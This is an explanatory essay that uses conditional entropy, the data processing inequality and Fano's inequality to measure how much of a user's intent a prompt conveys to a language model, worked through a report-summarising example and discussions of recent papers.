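# How much of a user's intent a prompt can convey: conditional entropy and the data processing inequality

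## Intent, prompt and output as random variables

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, the text a user sends it. The prompt usually conveys only part of what the user wants, and information theory can measure how much. Claude Shannon founded the field in 1948 to study communication over unreliable channels such as noisy telephone lines. Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, a short introduction for scientists from other fields, points out that Shannon's problem can be read as a receiver trying to learn the sender's intent from whatever arrives. That description applies almost literally to prompts. The argument relies mainly on two tools. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the intent that remains after someone has read the prompt. The data processing inequality is a theorem that implies no computation on the prompt alone can reduce that uncertainty.

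A user types "Summarise this report" and may want the summary to be short or long, for experts or lay readers, formal or plain, and with or without figures. These four two-way choices give 16 possible intents, which we assume for now are equally likely. The report is the same in every case, so it doesn't help identify the user's intent.

The intent G is what the user wants from this request, the prompt P is the exact text the user sends, and the output O is whatever the model returns, including any randomness in how it picks its words. All three are random variables. G is random even though the user presumably knows what they want, because its probabilities are those of someone who has not yet read the prompt and knows only how often users who send such requests want each of the 16 things.

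### How much a prompt leaves open

The entropy of the intent is the average uncertainty about it before anyone reads the prompt:

H(G) = −Σ Pr(g) log₂ Pr(g)

The sum runs over the possible intents g, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. With 16 intents at probability 1/16 each, H(G) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, one for each two-way choice. Equal probabilities give the largest possible entropy for 16 intents. If nine users in ten wanted a plain tone and the other choices stayed evenly split, the tone would contribute about 0.47 bits instead of 1, and H(G) would drop to about 3.47 bits.

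Chodrow justifies the logarithm with a guessing game. The guesser assigns a probability to every possible answer, then receives a penalty once the answer is revealed. Suppose the average penalty must be lowest when the guesser reports honest probabilities, and each penalty must depend only on the probability given to the actual answer. Then the penalty must be minus the logarithm of that probability, up to scale and an added constant. Entropy is the lowest average penalty a guesser can achieve. In the summary example, a guesser with no prompt can do no better than assign 1/16 to each wish, which gives a penalty of 4 bits every time.

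Conditional entropy is the same quantity once the guesser has the prompt:

H(G|P) = −Σ Pr(g, p) log₂ Pr(g|p)

The sum runs over all pairs of an intent g and a prompt p. (The minus sign is missing from this definition in Chodrow's notes. This is a slip, since the card example that follows it comes out positive.) If every user types "Summarise this report" whatever they want, the prompt gives no information about the intent, and H(G|P) is still 4 bits. Suppose instead that every user states two of the choices, the length and the reader, as in "Summarise this report in one page for a lay reader". There are four such prompts, and each fits four equally likely intents, so H(G|P) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

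The uncertainty that remains about a user's intent depends on what users with each intent tend to write, not just on the wording of one prompt. What a prompt omits can therefore be informative too. Suppose half of all users want figures, half of those ask for them, and nobody else mentions figures. A quarter of prompts then contain the request and leave no uncertainty about whether the user wants figures. In the other three quarters, the chance that the user wants figures falls from one half to one third, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average over all prompts is about 0.69 bits, compared with one bit if no user ever mentioned figures.

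H(G|P) is an average over prompts. It can never exceed H(G), but the entropy of the intent given one particular prompt can. When some intents are much more common than others, an unusual prompt can leave a reader less sure of the intent than before, because it makes the most common intent less likely.

Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, the average number of bits the prompt gives about the intent:

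I(G;P) = H(G) − H(G|P)

I(G;P) is 0 bits for the bare request and 2 bits for the prompt with two stated choices. Chodrow illustrates the idea with playing cards. The suit of a random card has 2 bits of entropy. Learning the card's colour removes one of them, but learning its face value removes none, because value and suit are independent. Much of what people put in prompts is similarly unrelated to their intent. For example, adding that the report arrived on Tuesday makes the prompt longer but leaves I(G;P) unchanged.

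Mutual information is symmetric, so I(G;P) also equals H(P) − H(P|G), the entropy of the prompt minus the entropy that remains once the intent is known. In the example, the four equally likely prompts have 2 bits of entropy, all of which reflect the intent. If users also chose at random between "lay reader" and "non-specialist", or between "expert" and "specialist", H(P) would rise to 3 bits. The extra bit would reflect only phrasing, so I(G;P) would stay at 2 bits.

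### The Markov property and the data processing inequality

So far the model has not entered the argument. What connects it to the intent is an assumption, the Markov property, which here means that the output is independent of the intent once the prompt is known. In symbols,

Pr(o|g, p) = Pr(o|p) for every intent g, prompt p and output o,

and the usual shorthand is G → P → O. Concretely, imagine two users who type exactly the same prompt, one hoping for a formal summary and the other for a plain one. Under the Markov property they face the same probabilities over outputs. They may well receive different summaries, since the model samples its words at random, but the difference has nothing to do with what they wanted. The property can fail when the model also conditions on side information, S, such as saved memory or earlier turns of the conversation.

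The data processing inequality is then:

if G → P → O, then I(G;O) ≤ I(G;P).

The proof needs one more quantity. Let I(G;O|P) = H(G|P) − H(G|P,O) be the information that the output adds for someone who already has the prompt. The chain rule breaks the information in the pair (P,O) into the part from one member and the part the other adds. Either member can go first:

I(G;P,O) = I(G;P) + I(G;O|P)

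I(G;P,O) = I(G;O) + I(G;P|O)

The first line follows from writing each term on the right as a difference of entropies. H(G|P) appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving H(G) − H(G|P,O), which is the left-hand side. The second line follows in the same way.

By the Markov property I(G;O|P) is zero, because the output adds nothing about the intent for a reader who holds the prompt. The two right-hand sides are equal, so

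I(G;P) = I(G;O) + I(G;P|O).

The last term is an average of mutual informations, one for each output. Mutual information is never negative, so I(G;O) cannot exceed I(G;P).

Chodrow states the theorem for the case where the third variable is a fixed function of the second, and adds in a footnote that conditional independence is enough. The footnote's version is the one to use for language models, because the same prompt can produce many different outputs, so O is generally not a function of P. The proof above does not require O to be a function of P.

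The proof also shows that the loss is exactly I(G;P|O), the information about the intent that the prompt would still add for someone who had seen only the output. In the earlier example, the prompt fixes length and reader. If the model always follows both instructions, anyone can infer both from the summary, and I(G;O) is 2 bits, the same as I(G;P). If it follows the length but writes for experts regardless, I(G;O) falls to 1 bit. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* gives the general condition for losing nothing: the output must be a sufficient statistic, meaning that it preserves everything in the prompt that bears on the intent. The summary will also be either formal or plain, and will either include figures or not, but the user didn't specify tone or figures, so the model's choices on them give no information about what the user wanted.

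Since H(G) is the same on both sides, subtracting each mutual information from it turns the inequality into a statement about remaining uncertainty:

H(G|O) ≥ H(G|P).

Someone who sees only the summary lacks at least 2 bits of the information needed to identify what the user wanted. The result extends to any number of stages, provided each stage uses only the output of the one before. TU Berlin applies it to a radio receiver, where an analogue-to-digital converter that rounds too coarsely loses information that no later stage can restore. The same limit applies to a system that condenses the user's prompt before passing it to a second model.

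### Where the inequality comes from and how recent papers use it

The substance of the data processing inequality goes back to Shannon's 1948 work: no operation on a received signal, even a partly random one, increases the rate at which the signal carries information about the message. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Shannon defined mutual information differently, and today's form is due to Robert Fano. Fano's inequality, which uses conditional entropy to set a minimum probability of guessing wrong, is the other standard tool for proving such limits.

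Several papers from 2026 apply one or both to language models. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask how well a listener could recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. The meaning corresponds to G and the utterance to P. In place of an output, they use any representation computed from the utterance, including a language model's internal activations. Their bound on recovery holds however much text the model was trained on. If people who share a context usually understand each other, as they assume, most of the shortfall comes from the missing context and little from the inherent vagueness of language.

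The setup in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) is closer to the summary example. A hidden task leads to a prompt, the system may rewrite the prompt internally, and the output depends on the task only through the resulting prompt. In one illustration, a patient's pain is a number between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Each score covers an interval of width 0.1, and the model receives the same report for every severity in that interval. If all severities are equally likely, the report carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however finely the patient can feel differences in pain. The best estimate is the midpoint of the interval, with a typical error of about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

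No model can remove that error, but it is very small and probably wouldn't change any treatment decision. So besides proving that some error must remain, we also need to show that it is large enough to matter. Mguni and colleagues assume this in their general theorem by considering tasks different enough that no single internal version of the prompt could serve two of them well.

The same mathematics applies to quantities other than intent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, compares one model that has the full context of a problem with several models that pass messages to each other. The messages depend on the correct answer only through the context, so they leave at least as much uncertainty about the answer as the context does. A single model with the full context can therefore, in principle, do at least as well as models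 that rely on the messages.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) objects that the result assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that a model gets as much out of a long context as out of a short one. Tran and Kiela had already tested what happens when this assumption fails. They corrupted contexts by masking and substituting parts of them, and the ordering reversed under heavy corruption. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which concerns the information present in a text rather than how much of it a given model manages to use.

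*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), a study of structured prompts, assumes the chain from intent to prompt to output. These papers use some of the same letters for different things. C is the prompt in Mguni and colleagues but the surrounding context in Cheng and Cotterell, and M stands for meanings in one paper and messages in another.

### The order of work

An argument of this kind about a real system has seven steps. Their order matters because a mistake in an early step makes the later ones unreliable.

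1. Define the intent. The 16 wishes were a stipulation. Someone who also cared about the language of the summary would have a longer list and a larger H(G).
2. Derive the limit. Two bits of remaining uncertainty is not yet an error rate, and it takes a further result, such as Fano's inequality, to get from one to the other.
3. Apply the inequality, which carries the limit over from the prompt to anything the model computes from it.
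4. Check the Markov property against the actual system, including whatever the model receives besides the prompt.
5. Allow for an imperfect reader. The limit holds for the best possible guesser, who knows the true probabilities and has unlimited computation, and a real model may fall well short of it.
6. Measure the quantities. This is harder than the tidy example suggests: Chodrow warns that mutual information requires a good estimate of the joint distribution, which people seldom have, and that a tiny value is hard to tell from zero.
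7. Add information. If the prompt leaves too much open, the remedy has to come from outside it, for instance from the user's answer to a question about tone.

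## Deciding what counts as the intent

The 4 bits of entropy in the summary example depended on the choice of 16 wishes. Anyone stating an entropy has to decide how finely to divide the intents, whose requests to count, and whether the user had a settled intent at all when typing the prompt.

### How finely to divide intents

Suppose we split each of the 16 wishes into 1,000 equally likely wordings, any of which the user would accept. This gives 16,000 intents and raises H(G) from 4 bits to log₂ 16,000, or about 14 bits. In general, the entropy of a choice made in two successive steps is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). Here the second step, choosing the wording, adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

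A prompt that states the length and the reader still gives 2 bits about the intent, since it leaves the wording open. But the remaining uncertainty, H(G|P), has risen from 2 bits to about 12, so the share of the intent that the prompt conveys has fallen from 50% to about 14%. The user is as likely to get a good summary as before. A claim that a prompt conveys 14% of the intent therefore means very little without the list of intents used to calculate it, because a finer list can make the percentage arbitrarily low.

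One remedy is to define an intent by the outputs that would satisfy it. Two wishes count as the same intent if the user would accept the same outputs for both, so the 1,000 wordings count as one intent. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar allowance when testing whether a model responds alike to prompts that express the same intent. It treats "three" and "3" as the same answer to "How much is 1+2?". *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, calls a detail "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. If intents are defined by the outputs that satisfy them, such a detail adds nothing to H(G).

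Grouping works less well when some users are pickier than others. Suppose a quarter of users insist on a formal tone, a quarter insist on a plain one, and half would accept either. These three groups have an entropy of 1.5 bits. If half of users insisted on a formal tone and half on a plain one, the entropy would be only 1 bit, even though those users would be harder to please. The extra half bit comes from uncertainty about whether the user cares, which a model doesn't need to resolve.

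Rate–distortion theory avoids this by counting only the bits needed to do well enough. Shannon introduced it with the remark that in practice we are interested "only in transmission to within a given tolerance". It requires a distortion measure, which is a number for how bad each output would be for each intent, and a tolerance D. The rate–distortion function is then

R(D) = the smallest I(G;O) among all ways of choosing outputs whose average distortion is at most D.

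*Deciding What to Learn* (2021) describes the rate-distortion function as the minimum number of bits, on average, that must get across to stay within the tolerance. In the tone example, let the distortion be 0 for an acceptable tone and 1 for an unacceptable one, and set D to 0. The policy that needs the fewest bits gives the insistent users what they want and tosses a coin for the rest. Half the outputs are formal, so the tone has 1 bit of entropy. Half a bit of that comes from the coin tosses, which leaves I(G;O) at 0.5 bits. Satisfying everyone therefore requires only 0.5 of the intent's 1.5 bits of entropy. By the same calculation, the 16,000 finely divided intents need 4 bits, just as the original 16 did.

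Tolerance can also be a matter of degree. Suppose each user has an exact summary length in mind, equally likely to be anything from 101 to 500 words. That is 400 possible lengths, or about 8.6 bits. If every user accepts a summary up to 50 words too long or too short, choosing between 150, 250, 350 and 450 words is enough, which takes 2 bits. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) applies the same reasoning to an agent that learns by trial which action is best. Finding a satisfactory action can take far less information than finding the best one.

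R(D) is a mutual information between intent and output, so the data processing inequality applies to it. If the prompt carries fewer than R(D) bits about the intent, no model given only the prompt can keep the average distortion within D.

Someone has to choose the distortion measure. A summary for the wrong reader may be useless, while one without figures may be a minor annoyance, though each counts as one bit of entropy. A distortion measure can weight these errors differently, but information theory doesn't supply the weights. Grünwald and Vitányi call a measure that captures lost meaning an "elusive notion".

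### Whose intents to count

The conditional entropy of the intent given a prompt depends on whose requests go into the distribution. Suppose ten people send "Summarise this report" equally often. Nine of them always want a short, plain summary for lay readers without figures, while the tenth is equally likely to want any of the 16 possibilities. The prompt leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about what each of the nine wants and 4 bits about what the tenth wants. For someone who doesn't know which of the ten is asking, it leaves about 0.82 bits.

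The ten people's individual entropies average 0.4 bits. As with the average over prompts, this average can never exceed the entropy for the whole population, but a single person's entropy can, as the tenth person's does. A model that always wrote the common summary would do very well across the population but would give the tenth person the wrong summary 15 times out of 16.

The distribution of intents should match the information available to the reader of the prompt. If the model receives nothing that identifies the user, the distribution should be that of the population that actually uses the system. If the model has a record of one person's earlier requests, that person's distribution is more accurate, although a few dozen requests may be too few to estimate it well.

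Mei and Church (2008), in *Entropy of Search Logs*, used this kind of calculation to study web search, including how much personalisation helps. They estimated a perplexity in the millions from the logs of Microsoft's MSN search engine, although the web may have had billions of pages at the time. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy, or the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to guess. A perplexity of a few million is a little over 20 bits of entropy, and one of a few billion is more than 30. Counting everything people could want therefore overstates the uncertainty if most of them want the same few things.

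### A single request

Even a distribution for one person covers many requests. Shannon's quantities are averages over a source and do not depend on what any particular message contains. As Grünwald and Vitányi point out, a source that can send only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, however complicated the messages are. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this probabilistic approach suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but did not see how to apply it to a novel. Requests to summarise a report are fairly similar to the telegrams in this respect, but a request for help with one particular wedding speech is less so, because it is hard to say what population it comes from.

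In the 1960s Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure of the information in an individual object. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints g and then stops. The conditional version, K(g|p), is the length of the shortest such program when it receives p as input. If g is a full description of what one user wants and p is that user's prompt, K(g|p) measures how much the prompt leaves out, without using probabilities.

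No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a string gives an upper limit on the string's complexity, but there is no general way to know that a shorter one doesn't exist.

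Two further problems would remain even if K were computable. First, its value depends on the programming language, by up to roughly the length of a program that translates one language into another. That difference is negligible for a large file but would be far larger than an intent of 4 bits. Second, under the algorithmic counterpart of the data processing inequality, processing p can increase the information about g by at most the length of the processing program, plus a constant. For a language model, that program includes the weights, which may take billions of bits to describe, so the inequality rules out almost nothing. Shannon's version needs no such extra term, because the probabilities already include everything the best possible guesser could know about users in general.

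On average, the two approaches nearly agree. The expected complexity of intents drawn from a distribution exceeds the distribution's entropy by at most about the complexity of the distribution itself. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* similarly reports that, when some distortion is allowed, individual objects can have rate–distortion curves quite unlike Shannon's, but the differences partly disappear after averaging. In practice, the nearest usable substitute for K(g|p) is the entropy of the intent given one particular prompt, which averages over everyone who would send that prompt but not over other prompts.

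### Whether the intent exists before the prompt

All of this assumes that G has a value before the user types anything. Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, states explicitly that the user's goal precedes the prompt and stays fixed as the standard for judging the output. In Peng's example, a user asks for "a competitive analysis for our product" and receives a polished analysis of the consumer market. The user had meant business clients all along and could have said so in the prompt. Peng calls the assumption a modelling commitment rather than a self-evident truth, and restricts the theory to single exchanges.

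Ram and colleagues would call that detail "underexpressed", because the user has a definite answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. A detail is "indeterminate" if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them. Until they read a draft, an undecided user is easy to confuse with an indifferent one, since neither can say what tone they want. A large share of the systems in the review deal with indeterminate or underconstrained details, though Ram and colleagues classified the assumptions about users built into each design, not what the users were thinking.

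*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an undecided user who asks for a personal essay, finds the first draft too neutral, and can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?". The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The user realises only then that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained, so asking about the tone at the start would not have helped.

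*DuetUI* (2025) also found, in a preliminary study, that users' intent emerged during the interaction instead of being fixed at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. One of them "deliberately didn't spend too long trying to think about what I wanted", preferring to see what the system guessed and correct it.

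Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because learning what you want is different from learning how to ask for it. In one exchange reproduced by Bäuerle and colleagues, a mathematician wanted a construction with fewer hyperplanes, but the search was stuck because near misses earned no credit. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team worked out a score that rewarded partial progress, which changed the specification but not what the mathematician wanted.

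### Modelling an intent that changes

If reading an output can change what the user wants, one variable is not enough. Let G₀ be the intent when the user writes the prompt, and G₁ the intent after the user has read the output. G₀ can include "undecided" as a possible value for each detail. If G₀ → P → O holds, then the data processing inequality applies as before:

I(G₀;O) ≤ I(G₀;P).

But G₁ depends on both G₀ and O, so I(G₁;O) can exceed I(G₁;P). Suppose all users type "Summarise this report" and are undecided about the tone. The model chooses formal or plain by a fair coin toss, and every user comes to want the tone they see. Then I(G₁;P) is 0 and I(G₁;O) is 1 bit. If only three quarters of users come to want the tone they see and the rest want the other, I(G₁;O) is still about 0.19 bits. The model has inferred nothing in either case, but a researcher who asked users what they wanted only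 after they had read the summary might conclude that the model had recovered information missing from the prompt.

Kim and colleagues use a separate intent for every turn of a conversation. The intent after each turn is the earlier one plus any refinements raised by a question or an example in the response. Someone who wants a poem about an animal might see a draft about a dog and realise that they want a pet. The user can only ask for what is already in the current intent.

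The possible refinements are fixed in advance, so a response can reveal a preference but not create one. We could then also define G as the whole set of hidden preferences, which would exist before the prompt even though the user couldn't state it, and the ordinary inequality would apply. This definition doesn't work if the output helps create the preference. Ram and colleagues think it often does when people choose from a system's suggestions, since different suggestions would have led to a different intent. They also warn of "induced" intents, where users come to believe the system's idea was their own.

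Kim and colleagues checked some of their assumptions against conversations in which 75 people used a model for a short writing task. Users genuinely reversed a preference in only 4 of the conversations, which supports the assumption that users seldom abandon a preference once they have found it. But this is weak evidence about whether the preferences existed beforehand, because someone can adopt a suggestion and stick to it. A better test would be to show similar users randomly chosen first drafts and compare what they end up wanting.

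### What else a prompt reveals

Prompts also contain information about the user that has little to do with the request. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail a prompt can lose before the model's answer gets worse. Their search could keep each name, place, date or similar detail, make it vaguer, or replace it with a placeholder. It started with the most heavily censored version of the prompt and restored details until the model's answer was as good as its answer to the original. GPT-4o judged the answers for open-ended tasks.

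On 315 open-ended prompts from real conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details. It needed a vaguer version of another 8.6% and the exact text of 5.7%. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed the exact text of 69.7%, so whether a detail can be left out depends partly on the model. Models were poor at predicting which details they could do without, and usually kept too many.

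These percentages count details rather than bits, and they come from prompts chosen for containing at least three details. The procedure also put the original details back into the answer before judging it, so a name at the end of a letter could count as dispensable even if the user wanted it there. A dispensable detail can still be informative. For example, a user's occupation might suggest whether they want a summary for experts, even if the model would have guessed correctly without it.

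A very broad definition of G would count personal details as part of the intent. If G included everything about the user's circumstances, a prompt full of names and dates would have a high I(G;P) even if it contained nothing about the kind of summary the user wanted.

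## From remaining uncertainty to a limit on recovery

A prompt that states the length and the reader leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the summary. To get an error rate from this, we treat the model as a guesser that has to name one of the 16 intents, and we count the guess as right only if all four choices match.

### Fano's inequality

Let Ĝ be a guess at the intent, worked out from the prompt and perhaps some random choices, and let e be the probability that it is wrong. With M possible intents, Fano's inequality is

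H(G|P) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

The inequality holds because the guesser can learn the true intent in two steps. The guesser first hears whether the guess was right, which supplies at most h(e) bits. After a right guess, nothing remains to be learned. After a wrong one, M − 1 intents remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Guesses are wrong a fraction e of the time, so the two steps supply at most h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) bits on average. Since they must supply everything the prompt left out, H(G|P) is at most that sum. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Fano proposed the inequality in 1952 and formally published it in 1961.

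In the summary example, M is 16 and H(G|P) is 2 bits. An error rate of 0.29 makes the right-hand side 0.87 + 1.13 = 2 bits, and any lower rate makes it smaller than H(G|P). So any guesser must be wrong at least about 29% of the time.

A simpler form replaces h(e) by its largest possible value, 1 bit, and M − 1 by M:

e ≥ (H(G|P) − 1) / log₂ M

This gives (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, a slightly weaker bound than 0.29 but much easier to rearrange. If all intents are equally likely beforehand, we can also write the bound as e ≥ 1 − (I(G;P) + 1)/log₂ M.

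*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) notes that the simplification loses little when M is moderate or large, but recommends the full form when there are only two possibilities. The earlier example, in which only half of the users who want figures ask for them, shows why. The prompt leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty on average, so the simple form gives a negative lower bound on the error rate, which rules out nothing. The full form gives a lower bound of about 18%. The best possible guesser assumes that users who don't mention figures don't want them. Three quarters of prompts don't mention figures, and a third of those come from users who want them, so the guesser is wrong for 25% of all prompts.

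Any arbitrariness in the list of intents also affects the bound from Fano's inequality. For the 16,000 finely divided intents, where H(G|P) is about 12 bits, the simple form gives an error probability of at least 0.79, but this counts a guess as wrong even if only its exact wording is off.

### What 2 bits of uncertainty allow

The true error in the summary example is 0.75, far above 0.29. The prompt leaves four equally likely intents, so the best possible guesser is right one time in four. Fano's inequality only limits how well a guesser can do. A companion result limits how badly the best possible guesser can do:

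probability of success ≥ 2^(−H(G|P))

Sason and Verdú (2017) list this among the known bounds in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*. The best possible guesser picks the most likely intent given the prompt. The entropy for that prompt is the average of −log₂ of the intents' probabilities, and the most likely intent has the smallest such value. Its probability is therefore at least 2 to the power of minus that entropy. Averaging over prompts preserves the result because 2^(−x) is a convex function. A model with the wrong probabilities can do worse than this bound, whereas Fano's inequality applies to every guesser.

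With 2 bits remaining, the best success rate can thus be anywhere from 0.25 to about 0.71, and both ends are attainable. For the prompt that states length and reader, it is 0.25.

For the upper one, suppose users pick from a menu of 16 prompts, each of which states all four choices. They pick the prompt that matches their intent 71% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other 15 at random. A reader who assumes the prompt matches the intent is right 71% of the time. Each of the other 15 intents has a probability of about 1.9%, so the entropy of the intent given the prompt is 2 bits. This case meets Sason and Verdú's condition for equality in Fano's inequality because, for every prompt, the chance of error is the same and all the wrong answers are equally likely.

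Real users are probably more mixed. Suppose half of them spell out all four choices and the other half type only "Summarise this report", regardless of what they want. The first group's prompts leave 0 bits of uncertainty and the second group's leave 4 bits. The average is again 2 bits, but the best possible success rate is about 0.53.

The ranking can also change if the model may offer several versions. Sason and Verdú extend their bounds to guessers who give a list of candidates and succeed if the list contains the true one. The table compares offering one summary with offering four different ones.

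| Prompts, each case leaving 2 bits on average | One summary | Four summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every user states two of the four choices | 25% | 100% |
| Users pick a complete prompt but sometimes the wrong one | 71% | 77% |
| Half state everything, half state nothing | 53% | 63% |

Four versions cover everything that a vague but accurate prompt leaves open. They help much less with a detailed prompt that may be wrong, because the error could be anywhere. A designer deciding whether to offer alternatives needs to know which kind of uncertainty users' prompts leave, and H(G|P) doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

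When H(G|P) is below 1 bit, a sharper bound, also on Sason and Verdú's list, limits the best possible guesser's error to at most half of H(G|P). In the figures example, this gives an upper limit of 0.34, compared with the lower limit of 0.18 and the true value of 0.25. Kovalevskij may have been the first to derive an upper bound of this kind, in 1965, though *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* reports that researchers disagree about who was first.

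If we know the probability of every intent given every prompt, we can calculate the best success rate directly by averaging the probability of the most likely intent over all prompts. The bounds are useful when that calculation is impractical, or when we know only a limit on how much information the prompt conveys about the intent.

### Why length is seldom the limit

The prompt's length is one possible source of such a limit. Since I(G;P) = H(P) − H(P|G), the information a prompt gives about the intent can't exceed the prompt's entropy, which is limited for a short text.

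The limit is usually high. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the entropy of 925 Reddit stories using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit), which gives 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit. Experiments in which people guess the next character give similar figures. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports about 1.20 bits per character for Ukrainian and cites an earlier figure of 1.22 for English.

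These figures are probably somewhat too high, since a better predictor would need fewer bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that on web text, bits per character keep falling slowly as the model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. But even at half a bit per character, 300 characters of English could carry 150 bits, while the summary example needs 4.

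Users' prompts can carry much less information than English text of the same length could. "Summarise this report in one page for a lay reader" has 50 characters, and text of that length might carry about 50 bits if we knew nothing about what the writer would say. In the example, users send only four different prompts, so H(P) is 2 bits. The prompt leaves 2 bits of intent open because the user didn't mention two things, not because they ran out of space. Adding "Formal tone, no figures." would settle both in another 24 characters.

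Conversely, a long prompt can have high entropy and still leave the same questions open, because most of its bits may describe the subject of the report or reflect one choice of phrase over another. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) studies how many tokens one can delete from a prompt before a model's answers get worse. It illustrates the problem with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* and the question "How were the times?". A program given the question can cut the passage to "best worst", but without it the program also has to keep the words about wisdom, belief, light and hope, in case the question is about those.

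Nagle and colleagues also built a set of artificial prompts small enough that they could compute the best possible trade-off between length and accuracy. Most existing methods of shortening prompts fell far short of it. Their own method, which used the question, beat even the best possible method that ignored the question. So whether a token is redundant depends on what the user is asking. But they shortened only the background text, not the question, so their results don't show how briefly someone can state an intent.

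Prompt length can become the limit when the intent is very detailed. Someone who wants a specific text of 3,000 characters, word for word, may need to convey about 3,000 bits, and the prompt will have to be about as long as the text. An interface can also impose a limit, as the ten-point pain scale does in the earlier example.

### A minimum loss for prompted models

Mguni and colleagues use Fano's inequality to prove that, for some sets of tasks, a model that learns the task only from a prompt must fall short. Their hidden task corresponds to G. Theorem 1 concerns a set of K equally likely tasks that together make up a share α of what users ask for. It assumes that Z, the prompt after any internal rewriting, carries at most B bits about which of the K tasks the user has in mind.

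Each task has an ideal probability distribution over outputs. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this ideal distribution and the one the model uses. In the guessing game from Chodrow's notes, this is the average extra penalty for reporting the model's probabilities when the ideal ones are correct. The loss is zero only if the two distributions match.

The paper assumes that no single internal version of the prompt serves two tasks well. Precisely, for any two tasks in the set and any Z, the model's losses on the two tasks average at least some positive number δ, whatever output distribution it uses.

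The proof turns the model's behaviour into a guess. Given Z, look at the model's output distribution and name the task whose ideal distribution is closest to it. If this names the wrong task, the model's loss on the true task is at least as large as its loss on the named one. The two losses average at least δ, so the loss on the true task must be at least δ. By the simple form of Fano's inequality, the guess is wrong with probability at least 1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K. Putting these together,

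average loss ≥ α δ [1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K],

or zero if the bracket is negative. (The paper's longer proof of the theorem includes an inequality that can fail when four tasks are equally likely, but the argument given here, from a separate lemma in its appendix, is enough.)

With 1,024 tasks and 6 bits, the bound is 1 − 7/10, so a model misidentifies the task at least 30% of the time. The full form of Fano's inequality raises this only to 31%. As in the summary example, the actual error rate may be much higher. If the 6 bits narrow the choice to 16 equally likely tasks, even the best possible guess is wrong 94% of the time.

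The theorem's lower bound on loss can also be far below the smallest loss a model can achieve. A model that can produce any output distribution can split its probability evenly between the ideal distributions of two tasks, which gives a loss of at most 1 bit on either. So δ can't exceed 1 bit for such a model, and the lower bound here is at most 0.3 bits, even if the 1,024 tasks cover everything users ask for. But if the tasks call for entirely different outputs, the smallest achievable loss is exactly H(G|Z), which is 4 bits.

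#### Where the limit on information comes from

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on B, which Mguni and colleagues assume and do not measure. They derive a value for B in one case, where users trade off good results against a penalty for departing from their usual way of writing prompts. The average departure then limits how much information a prompt conveys. But this shows only that B is finite, and a finite limit can be far too large to matter. Similarly, for prompts with images, they point out that a model's internal representation has finite capacity but do not estimate it.

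The minimum loss disappears once B reaches log₂ K − 1, which is 9 bits for 1,024 tasks. If a few hundred characters of English can carry 300 bits, the theorem gives a positive minimum only for sets of more than 2³⁰¹ tasks. Such sets exist, since there are more than 2³⁰¹ different texts someone might want reproduced exactly, and the theorem is only that some sets of tasks are out of reach. But when people worry about vague prompts, they usually have more ordinary requests in mind.

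For those requests, B is small when users leave out details. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that B measures how much relevant information the prompt conveys, not how long the prompt is. But in their abstract they call language itself a "compressed and capacity-limited interface", which wrongly blames language if users could have supplied the missing details in one more sentence.

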